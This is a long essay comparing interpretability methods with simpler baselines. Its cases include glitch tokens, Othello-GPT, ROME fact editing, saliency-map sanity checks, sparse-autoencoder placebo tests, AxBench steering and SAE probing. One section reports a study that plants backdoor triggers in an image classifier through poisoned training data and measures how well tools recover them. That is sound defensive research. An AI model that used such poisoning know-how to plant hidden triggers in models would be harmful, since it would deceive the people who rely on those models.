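The rival method is to ask the model to repeat every token in its vocabulary. If each prompt and reply together came to 40 tokens, testing the whole vocabulary would take about two million tokens, a modest job even in 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins did this once they knew what to look for. They asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens, discarded those it could repeat, and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374, of which they considered about 133 truly weird. The rest were mostly fragments of ordinary words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

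The exhaustive test therefore worked, and found tokens that the clusters had not, but there is no clear record of anyone running it earlier. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread dated 2 February, a few days before the post, invites readers to try getting GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". One user there had already used models' replies to such tokens to tell the models apart. Rumbelow and Watkins had worked on the subject through January, so people in the thread may have got the idea from them. A few people may also have already known of the behaviour.

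In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a reader linked to an earlier exploration of GPT-2's embeddings that had found a crowded region of odd tokens. The best guess offered there was that these tokens were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but missing from the text used to train the model. Other readers searched the web and traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who post in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. If someone filtered those posts out before training, the model would have had tokens for the usernames but almost no training on them.

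Others then copied the simple method. One reader sent tokens one at a time to a smaller OpenAI model and found a new anomaly, "herical". In *SmartyHeaderCode*, Adam Yedidia searched 2,000 tokens from the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a program that produced a fair number of false alarms. Fell extended the search in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*. Their success doesn't show that they would have thought of the method without the earlier posts, and Fell says those posts inspired his.

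So the fault could have been found fairly easily without interpretability. But it was the embeddings that led Rumbelow and Watkins to it, and a critic who points to the repeat-every-token test is relying on what they found. Model internals also remained useful afterwards. In 2024 Land and Bartolo wrote in *Fishing for Magikarp* that a consistent way of identifying such tokens was still missing. Their method uses the model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens and then prompts the model to check them, which is quicker than prompting it with every token.

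### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of random legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The trained model proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

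Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model tracked the board or relied on superficial patterns in the lists. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations, and the best got only 1.7% of squares wrong. With an untrained network, the probes got about a quarter wrong, so the low error was not simply due to the probes computing the board. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe results alone, because it shows that the model uses the information.

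Behavioural tests can also establish part of this. The researchers ran one by removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, nearly a quarter of the games, and training a new model on the rest. The new model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games with the missing opening, so it can't have been reciting memorised games.

Toshniwal and colleagues had used another in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination. They could therefore give a model a game and a starting square and judge from its continuation, without examining its activations, whether it had tracked which piece stood there.

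A third possible test uses the fact that two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If the same player moves next, a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both sequences. Vafa and colleagues (2024) later ran tests of this kind. The model trained on random games did well, while one trained on tournament games did badly. The mathematics behind the tests dates from the 1950s, so someone could have run them in 2022.

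These tests can establish that the model behaves as though it tracks the board, but not that it contains a readable, editable copy of the board. The model receives the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction, so in principle it could compute which moves are legal without forming such a copy.

Li and colleagues had looked for squares marked black or white, and simple linear probes had done poorly. In a 2023 follow-up, Nanda found that linear probes worked well if he asked instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model's moves would be equally legal under either scheme, so finding out which one it used required looking at its internals rather than playing against it.

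Othello-GPT is therefore the clearest of the five cases in which a finding needed interpretability, but the finding is about the model's internals. Someone who only wanted evidence that a language model can learn more than surface patterns could have got much of it by studying the model's behavior. The researchers also trained the small model for this purpose, on a game where they always knew the correct board, so their success is little evidence that interpretability can read a large model whose contents nobody can check.

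### Making the next claim easier to judge

Fischhoff's students could not ignore an answer just because he asked them to, so telling researchers to be careful is not enough. They have to record what they expect before they know the answer. Psychologists call this preregistration, which *Ten simple rules for designing and conducting undergraduate replication projects* defines as sharing a study's question, hypotheses, design, measures and planned analysis publicly before the study begins. An interpretability team could write down which prompts, data searches and training runs a competent person would try on the problem, how long these should take, and what would count as finding the cause, all before examining the model's internals.

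The record should also include the definition of success. In *Replication After Collins*, a study of how psychologists repeat one another's experiments, one researcher says that people will otherwise interpret the result in their own way. Models that everyone has already used present another difficulty, because a team may have seen how they behave before writing its plan. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* deals with a similar problem in psychology, where the data may exist before the plan. A team studying a released chatbot should at least state what it has already seen the chatbot do.

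Researchers can't preregister an accidental discovery like that of the glitch tokens, but they can usually preregister a prediction it suggests. Rumbelow and Watkins could have predicted that the odd tokens would lie close to the average embedding in every model, which is false for the largest GPT-2. They reported this failure without having preregistered the prediction, but some teams would not have.

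The easiest remedy for cherry-picking is to show a random sample next to the best examples. A paper that displays six impressive features can also display 50 randomly chosen ones and report the share of those that a reader who hadn't seen the labels could describe. Similarly, a laboratory that wants to show that interpretability helps with debugging could list every fault it investigated over six months and examine a random 20 in detail, whether or not the tools contributed.

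Readers also need to know how many attempts were made, including abandoned tasks and settings, so that they can adjust their standards. If there were 20 independent attempts, a stricter test that cuts each one's chance of a lucky win from 5% to 0.25% brings the chance of any lucky win down to about 5%. The stricter test will miss some tools that really work, so it is often better to repeat a promising result once on a new task chosen in advance.

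The most direct protection against hindsight is a baseline team that doesn't know the answer. It should work on the same terms as the interpretability team and from the same description of the problem. The wording of that description can reveal the answer. "Find out whether some tokens break this model" gives away most of the glitch-token discovery, whereas "find unexpected failures in this model" gives away almost nothing. A fair test of the repeat-every-token method would have given teams the second wording in January 2023 and counted how many thought of the method. Nobody can recruit those teams now, because too many people have heard of SolidGoldMagikarp. Researchers who want blind baseline teams have to arrange them before they publish, or plant a new fault that only the organisers know about.

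## Whether credit belongs to the tool or to the hypothesis

A baseline team that already knows to test odd tokens starts with a hypothesis. Compared with that team, an interpretability tool will seem to add much less, even if supplying that hypothesis is the most useful thing the tool does.

### Four steps in a discovery

Getting from a puzzling model to a practical result usually takes four steps:

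1. Choose where to look.
2. Form a hypothesis.
3. Test it.
4. Act on it.

A tool that helps with only one of these four may get credit for all of them. In the language-switching case, the flaw was visible in the outputs, and the activation readings helped mainly with the hypothesis. With the glitch tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins learned where to look from the embeddings and did most of the remaining work by prompting. Saying that interpretability found the bug would be half true in both cases.

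Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by crediting prompting with a hypothesis that it only confirmed.

### An experiment with and without the hypothesis

One way to separate the tool's contribution from the hypothesis's is to give the hypothesis to some investigators and withhold it from others. Suppose the organisers plant faults in a set of models and randomly assign investigators to four groups with the same time limit. The success rates here are invented.

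| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis supplied | 20% | 65% |
| Hypothesis supplied | 70% | 72% |

The tool adds 45 points for investigators who start with no hypothesis, and 2 points for those who already have one. Statisticians call the difference between these gains an interaction:

(72 − 70) − (65 − 20) = −43 points

This tool is useful almost entirely for supplying the hypothesis, since it does little for people who only have to test one and act on it. It would seem indispensable to someone who saw only the top row, where people start without the hypothesis, but useless to someone who saw only the bottom row, where they already have it. Critics looking back tend to judge the tool by the bottom row, because everyone has the hypothesis once a discovery is public.

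The right baseline for such a tool is therefore another source of hypotheses, such as a list of faults from earlier models, a colleague new to the problem, or a language model that reads a few hundred outputs and proposes explanations. If the language model's suggestions got investigators to 60%, the interpretability tool's advantage would be 5 points, not 45.

If the success rates were instead 20% with neither the tool nor the hypothesis, 25% with the tool alone, 30% with the hypothesis alone and 75% with both, the tool would mainly be useful for testing the hypothesis. Othello-GPT is a bit like this. Anyone might have guessed that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, but confirming it took a test on the activations.

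In such an experiment, about 15 investigations per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 65%, but reliably telling 72% from 70% would take around 8,000. A small trial could therefore show that the tool adds much less once investigators have a hypothesis, but not that it adds nothing.

The organisers should also hand out some wrong hypotheses. People who have a hunch don't know whether it is right. A tool that helps them drop a bad one quickly would look worthless in a trial where every supplied hypothesis was true. The comparison between SHIFT and word deletion had a similar gap, because everyone involved already knew that gender was the misleading cue.

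### Editing facts in GPT models

Researchers can also split the credit for a past success, if they later test its steps separately. The best example is a method for changing single facts in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where a model stores a fact, using a technique they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

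1. The model runs normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and probably gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is

P(correct answer, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(correct answer, noisy run)

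Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at this token seemed to come from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between tokens.

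Meng and colleagues then built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the weights of one feed-forward layer as a memory, in which a key vector for the subject retrieves a value vector holding what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key, searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the weights from W to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

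where k is the key, C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and what the layer returned before. This makes the key retrieve the new value while disturbing other memories as little as possible.

The researchers tested the editor, ROME, on 7,500 false facts from a dataset they had built for the purpose. They combined three measures into a score out of 100: whether the edit succeeded, whether it carried over to paraphrases, and whether it left similar subjects unchanged. ROME scored 89.2, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1, and fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights could change scored 66.9. On an older, easier benchmark, ROME was only about as good as its best rivals.

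The researchers also tried editing at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where causal tracing had pointed. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. All four steps then seemed to support one another, since the researchers had found the place by tracing, explained it as a memory, and used the edits both to test that explanation and to put it to use.

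Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link one fact at a time and found a problem that the averages had hidden. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, measured how strongly tracing pointed to each layer for each fact, and then edited the fact at several layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor normally edit. If the location matters, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds more of the fact.

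Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict from each piece of information.

| Information used | Share of variation in edit success explained |
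|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who knows which layer the edit is in learns almost nothing more from tracing the particular fact.

Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain, since a measure that is nearly always close to its maximum can't correlate strongly with anything. The researchers also tried three other editing methods and four variations on the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

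Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer may override what the model has gathered at others. This fits the original paper's conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. But it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer already stored the fact.

ROME deserves credit for editing because its score doesn't depend on why it works. The idea of treating a layer as a memory also deserves some credit, since ROME's formula comes from it, although the idea dates from the 1970s. Causal tracing deserves the least credit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens, though Hase and colleagues note that a check on individual facts would be stronger evidence. Tracing can no longer support the claim that finding where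 a fact is stored shows where to edit it.

The obvious alternative to causal tracing is to try every layer on a few dozen sample facts and keep the best layer. This should work about as well, because so much of the variation depends on the layer alone, and it requires no theory of where facts are stored. Later users often don't trace at all. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME at a software library's default layer, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". Such defaults may still be partly based on tracing, since the usual choice of layer 6 in GPT-J came from averaged tracing results.

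### Running the tool where there is nothing to find

Causal tracing measured something real about the model, even if it was a poor guide to editing. Some tools don't do even that, because their output hardly depends on what the model has learned. A placebo test checks for this by running the tool where there is nothing to find.

Some of the saliency maps that Marks used as his example of an illusory insight failed such a test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, until it got more than 95% of those images right. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

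When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, its plain gradient maps changed. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Maps from GradCAM, a coarser method, also changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no neural network. Some other methods gave intermediate results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network was random, but the information about which pixels counted for or against the answer was gone.

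*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images, so a failure isn't always the tool's fault. In a picture of a single bird, even a good map has little to highlight except the bird. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other tools. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

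The paper proposes comparing a result from a trained network with results from B copies whose weights are random. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on random networks.

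BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A word like "awful" reveals a review's opinion, and even random layers pass on some information about which words are present. The probe is accurate, but training the network contributed little to that accuracy. Training helped more in a third test, where probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The trained model's later layers clearly beat random ones, although the word vectors at the bottom of the network already held much of the information.

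### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Placebo tests matter especially for SAEs, because researchers often judge SAE features by whether they look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model explained what the feature responds to, then used that explanation to judge which words in new examples had activated the feature.

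In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially when the models were large. When the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise, features scored near chance, so the scoring method could at least detect features with no pattern. But the standard score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is. Most features in random models responded to one word or a few, at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

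Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version they fixed the direction of each feature at random, in another they fixed the inputs that make it fire, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These were their main comparisons, on scales where higher is better:

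| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well people or models can describe features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random SAEs are a less complete placebo than an untrained model, because the parts that aren't frozen still learn. Even the third version only requires each feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by about 37 degrees. A feature can therefore start unrelated to a concept and end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The small gaps are still a serious problem for anyone who cites high scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data with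 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they reconstructed the data fairly well.

The evidence is mixed. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs trained on a one-billion-parameter language model with SAEs trained on a random version of it. The SAEs from the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use labelled concepts. Part of this difference comes from the models themselves, because ordinary probes on the activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The result of the placebo test therefore depends on which score it uses.

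Placebo tests are becoming standard advice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a method on a meaningless baseline and checking that the results get worse. If the results don't get worse, and a hypothesis from the tool turns out to be right, the credit probably belongs to the input or to the person who read the output. Such a tool can still help by accident. For example, a map that only traces edges might draw a doctor's attention to a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. But a simple edge detector would have done the same, so the map would have to outperform that baseline.

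### When the tool only supplies the hypothesis

A good hypothesis is valuable even if all the evidence for it comes from the model's behaviour. Examining a neuron in CLIP suggested writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog, and that was a real contribution even though the test needed only an image and CLIP's answer. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts from its statistical demands exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses, not test them. A researcher can take a hypothesis from an unreliable tool as long as someone tests it properly.

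This is now one of the main defences of SAEs. They have often lost to simpler methods at classification and steering, but in those tasks people already know which concept they are after. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle tells researchers to use SAEs to discover unknowns, defends them for the opposite situation. Movva and colleagues developed a way of doing this for collections of text, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes in three steps. Suppose someone wants to know why readers rate some reviews as more helpful than others:

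1. An SAE turns a vector representing each review into a short list of active features.
2. A statistical model picks the features that best predict the ratings.
3. A language model compares reviews that strongly activate each chosen feature with reviews that don't activate it, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The sentence is a hypothesis, such as "helpful reviews mention how long the product lasted", which someone can test on other reviews without the SAE. The 2026 paper changes the second step so that feature selection accounts for other factors the researcher names. Otherwise, the method might pick a feature only because it correlates with, say, the length of the review.

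*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares an SAE with another source of hypotheses, as the invented experiment requires. One task was to find what distinguishes one leading language model's answers from those of others. The alternatives to the SAE were procedures in which a language model read the answers and proposed differences, with the help of summaries or clustering. A hypothesis counted as valid if a language model judge found the feature more often in one set of answers than in the other, by more than one percentage point.

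In the three comparisons of many models at once, the SAE's hypotheses were valid more often than the language models' hypotheses. In the other three, the two approaches did about equally well. The paper suggests that the language models lost information when they condensed many answers into summaries or groups. This result favours SAEs against a sensible baseline, but the bar for validity was low. A difference of just over one point can be real but useless, and the measure doesn't show whether a hypothesis was surprising.

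This case also complicates what "looking inside" means, because the SAE analysed text that the models under study had written, and nobody needed access to those models' internals. The investigation treated the models as black boxes and used an interpretability tool to read their outputs.

Counting valid hypotheses also leaves out what they cost. Suppose a source takes g hours to produce n hypotheses, each takes t hours to test, and a share p of them are true. The time per confirmed hypothesis is

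(g + n × t) / (n × p)

Suppose an interpretability tool takes 20 hours to produce 50 hypotheses, of which 2% are true, while a language model takes one hour to produce 50, of which 1% are true. If each test takes an hour, each confirmed hypothesis takes 70 hours with the tool and 102 with the language model. If each test takes six minutes, it takes 25 hours with the tool and 12 with the language model. Better hypotheses therefore matter more when tests take longer. Testing a glitch token takes one short prompt, so trying the whole vocabulary was practical once someone had thought of it.

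## What direct comparisons on known tasks have found

In many experiments, researchers choose a target in advance instead of searching for a hypothesis. The target may be a concept to detect or a flaw they planted, and they test whether an interpretability method finds it more reliably than a simpler method does. In 2023, critics asked for more such comparisons, but one of the best known had already appeared.

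### Predicting what excites a network

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well feature visualisation helps people predict what will excite a feature map, a group of neurons in an image classifier that detect the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly excited the feature map. In some trials they could consult synthetic images made by the method in Olah's 2017 article, nine that excited the feature map as much as possible and nine that excited it as little as possible. In other trials they had 18 ordinary photographs that excited it most or least, or no help.

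Without help, the ten participants did little better than chance, which was 50%. They got 82% right with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs. On the trials they got right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people got 72% right with the synthetic images and 91% with the photographs. Researchers tend to publish their clearest visualisations, a habit Casper later complained about, so Borowski and colleagues also checked whether this selection matters. People did slightly better with hand-picked feature maps than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

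Photographs are a strong baseline here partly because the questions were also about photographs. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that people mainly want to know how a network treats ordinary inputs. But one supposed advantage of synthetic images is that they can show a pattern that no photograph in the collection contains, and this task can't reveal that advantage.

To find the photographs, the researchers had to run the classifier on a large set of images and record how strongly each one excited the feature map, so the photographs weren't a black-box baseline either. The study therefore compares two ways of showing people what the same internal component responds to. It is good evidence for using photographs when they are available, but it doesn't test whether anyone needed to look inside the network.

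Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that people use both kinds of image together, but Borowski and colleagues left that combination for future work. In their main experiment, people scored 92% with photographs alone, so the combination could have added at most 8 percentage points. A useful test would need harder questions, such as pairs of photographs that activate the feature map by similar amounts.

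### Finding planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a task for situations in which the user has no image that shows the problem. They planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier by tampering with its training data. Four of the triggers were small patches, four were visual styles and four were everyday objects. For example, the classifier labeled pictures "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time when a smiley emoji was pasted onto them, and "cicada" 30.8% of the time when they contained a fork.

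The researchers first tested 16 tools that make saliency maps on an easier version of the task. They gave the tools images that already contained a patch and measured how closely each tool's map matched the patch's location. Only one tool, occlusion, consistently beat the baseline, which was an edge detector. Occlusion covers part of an image and records how the output changes, which doesn't require access to the network's internals. Five of the six tools that alter the input in this way beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten that use gradients did.

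The main test used nine tools that create images from scratch to provoke the wrong answer. For each trojan and each tool, 100 people looked at ten of these images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, people identified the trigger less than half the time, and no tool worked on the visual styles. Showing people the images from all nine tools at once gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

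The tools that focused on the classifier's output did better than those that examined its internals. For example, visualising the output neuron for "bullfrog" was more helpful than visualising ten inner neurons connected with it. Three of the best tools came from research on attacking classifiers. They search for a patch that changes the classifier's answer, without trying to explain what any neuron does.

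In this test, the only baseline for people using the tools was random guessing. Someone with access to the classifier could have pasted each of the eight options onto a few pictures and identified the smiley almost immediately. The survey therefore measures how informative the tools' images are, but can't show that anyone needed them. Casper and colleagues also warn that classifiers learn planted trojans unusually strongly, so real bugs may be harder to find.

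A real investigator doesn't have a list of eight options, and one of the new tools shows how a classifier's internals might help without one. The tool starts with 265,457 small natural images that might fool the classifier. Testing each on 50 pictures would take about 13 million runs. Instead, the tool compares the classifier's activations for these images with its activations for artificial patches known to fool it, then tests only the 300 closest matches. This takes 15,000 runs, plus one run for each natural image and the work of making the artificial patches. The baseline here is a brute-force search that could find the same images, so using the internals mostly saves time.

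### Steering a model towards a concept

By 2025 much of the argument was about sparse autoencoders in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with about a dozen other methods on two tasks. In steering, a model had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary request. In detection, a method had to identify whether a passage contained the concept. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

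Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the request (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any rating was zero. A fluent, relevant answer that ignored the concept therefore scored nothing, and so did one that was all about the concept but ignored the request. For detection, the measure was AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

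| Method | What it had for each concept | Steering, out of 2 | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 72 examples with the concept | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a direction in the activations | 144 labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 144 labelled examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
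| Plain probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 144 labelled examples | not tested | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | A description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 144 labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting is a strong baseline for steering because developers train these models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an instruction. For the same reason, prompting works better on a better model. In *AxBench*, its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE's stayed close to 0.17. A language model wrote the steering prompts, so the results didn't depend on a person's skill at prompting. Prompting was a reasonable baseline for an engineer who wants the model to talk about something, because the engineer would try it first, but it may be the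 wrong one for someone who wants to know whether a feature affects the model in the way its label suggests.

At detecting concepts, the simplest methods that use a model's internals did slightly better than prompting. One of them only subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. This result supports using a model's internals, but not using an SAE. The task also seems fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues point out that this classifier could exploit statistical quirks in the passages, which a language model had written.

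The SAE's labels explain part of its poor results. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose a feature instead, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. So for most concepts the SAE had a useful feature, but relying on the automatic labels led to the wrong choice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing features with the labelled examples slightly lowered the steering score, however. A feature that detects a concept isn't necessarily good for producing it, and the plain probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE.

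### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs, and their title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They used the larger Gemma model but relabelled its SAE features with the help of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Users there tag their own posts, so a feature that is often active in posts with the tag "baseball" and rarely in others probably represents baseball. The procedure had three main steps:

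1. Score how well each feature's activity matches each tag, ignoring tags that appear fewer than 50 times.
2. Discard features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
3. Keep the 50 best matches.

On several of the 11 sites they used, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They tuned the procedure on seven of the sites and one layer of the model, and it also worked on another layer. Dropping the second step made only a modest difference, so features chosen by when they are active also influenced what the model writes. This corrects *AxBench*, where SAE features had seemed poor at steering.

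It is less clear that SAEs have caught up with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier paper and did not run it on their own concepts. Those concepts seem to be easier, because prompting also did better on them, so LoRA might have done better too. The comparison also left out most of the SAE's features. Wu and colleagues started from 500 concepts and tested how well each method handled them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched many thousands of features for the ones that best matched a tag. Their selected features steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so some of the improvement came from choosing good features. Their result shows that an SAE has some features that steer well, but it may not have one for the particular concept someone needs.

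The two papers also disagree about how the original test set steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, while they tuned it separately for each. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept in *AxBench*. Tuning the strength for each feature therefore probably explains less of the improvement than the reply implies.

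Prompting still came first in the 2026 comparison. When the judge rated only whether the concept appeared, SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting, which suggests that the remaining gap in the full ratings came from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They think SAEs are more useful in research, where steering can test whether a feature's label is right.

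### Probing when the data are poor

Plain probes do well when there are plenty of good examples, so SAEs might have an advantage when examples are scarce or unreliable. If an SAE has already separated the model's activations into meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses a few of those concepts should be less likely to learn a coincidental pattern in the examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

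Their SAE classifier used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The rivals were five standard ways of training a classifier on the raw activations. The researchers then imagined someone who trains every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They measured

gain = test score when SAE classifiers are among the choices − test score when they are not

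This is how much the SAE helps someone who already has the usual methods. It can be negative, because the classifier that scores best on the validation set may do worse than another on new data.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the SAE classifier was the one picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average gain was slightly below zero. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- With as few as two training examples, adding SAEs gave no meaningful improvement on average.
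- The same was true when one class made up as little as 5% of the data.
- When the researchers gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label, SAE classifiers did no better than an ordinary probe. They compared the two directly here, because the validation labels were also unreliable.
- On eight tasks where the new data differed in kind from the training data, an ordinary probe usually generalised better.

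One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on a French translation of the text. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it mostly detected English words rather than the concept it had seemed to represent.

A plain probe is hard to beat here because an SAE computes its features from the same activations that the probe reads, and loses some detail in doing so. The SAE's only possible advantage is presenting the information in a more convenient form, and with these SAEs that did not make up for the loss. *Beyond the Black Box* also found that plain probes did better than SAE-based ones.

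The size of the SAE's disadvantage depended on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset when the SAE classifiers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. On 60 of their own tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such classifiers won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that read only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, by learning which tokens to give more weight, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Some of the SAE's wins in the first comparison had therefore come from reading more of the text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post they had written a few months earlier.

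The researchers also looked for uses that a classification score would miss. One SAE feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of those labels were wrong. In another dataset, the researchers used a feature that responded to punctuation to discover that AI-written text usually ended in a full stop, while human text usually ended in a space. An ordinary probe could also find both problems, but they tried it only after finding them with the SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature still classified grammar considerably more accurately than a probe trained on the faulty data.

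### Detecting harmful requests

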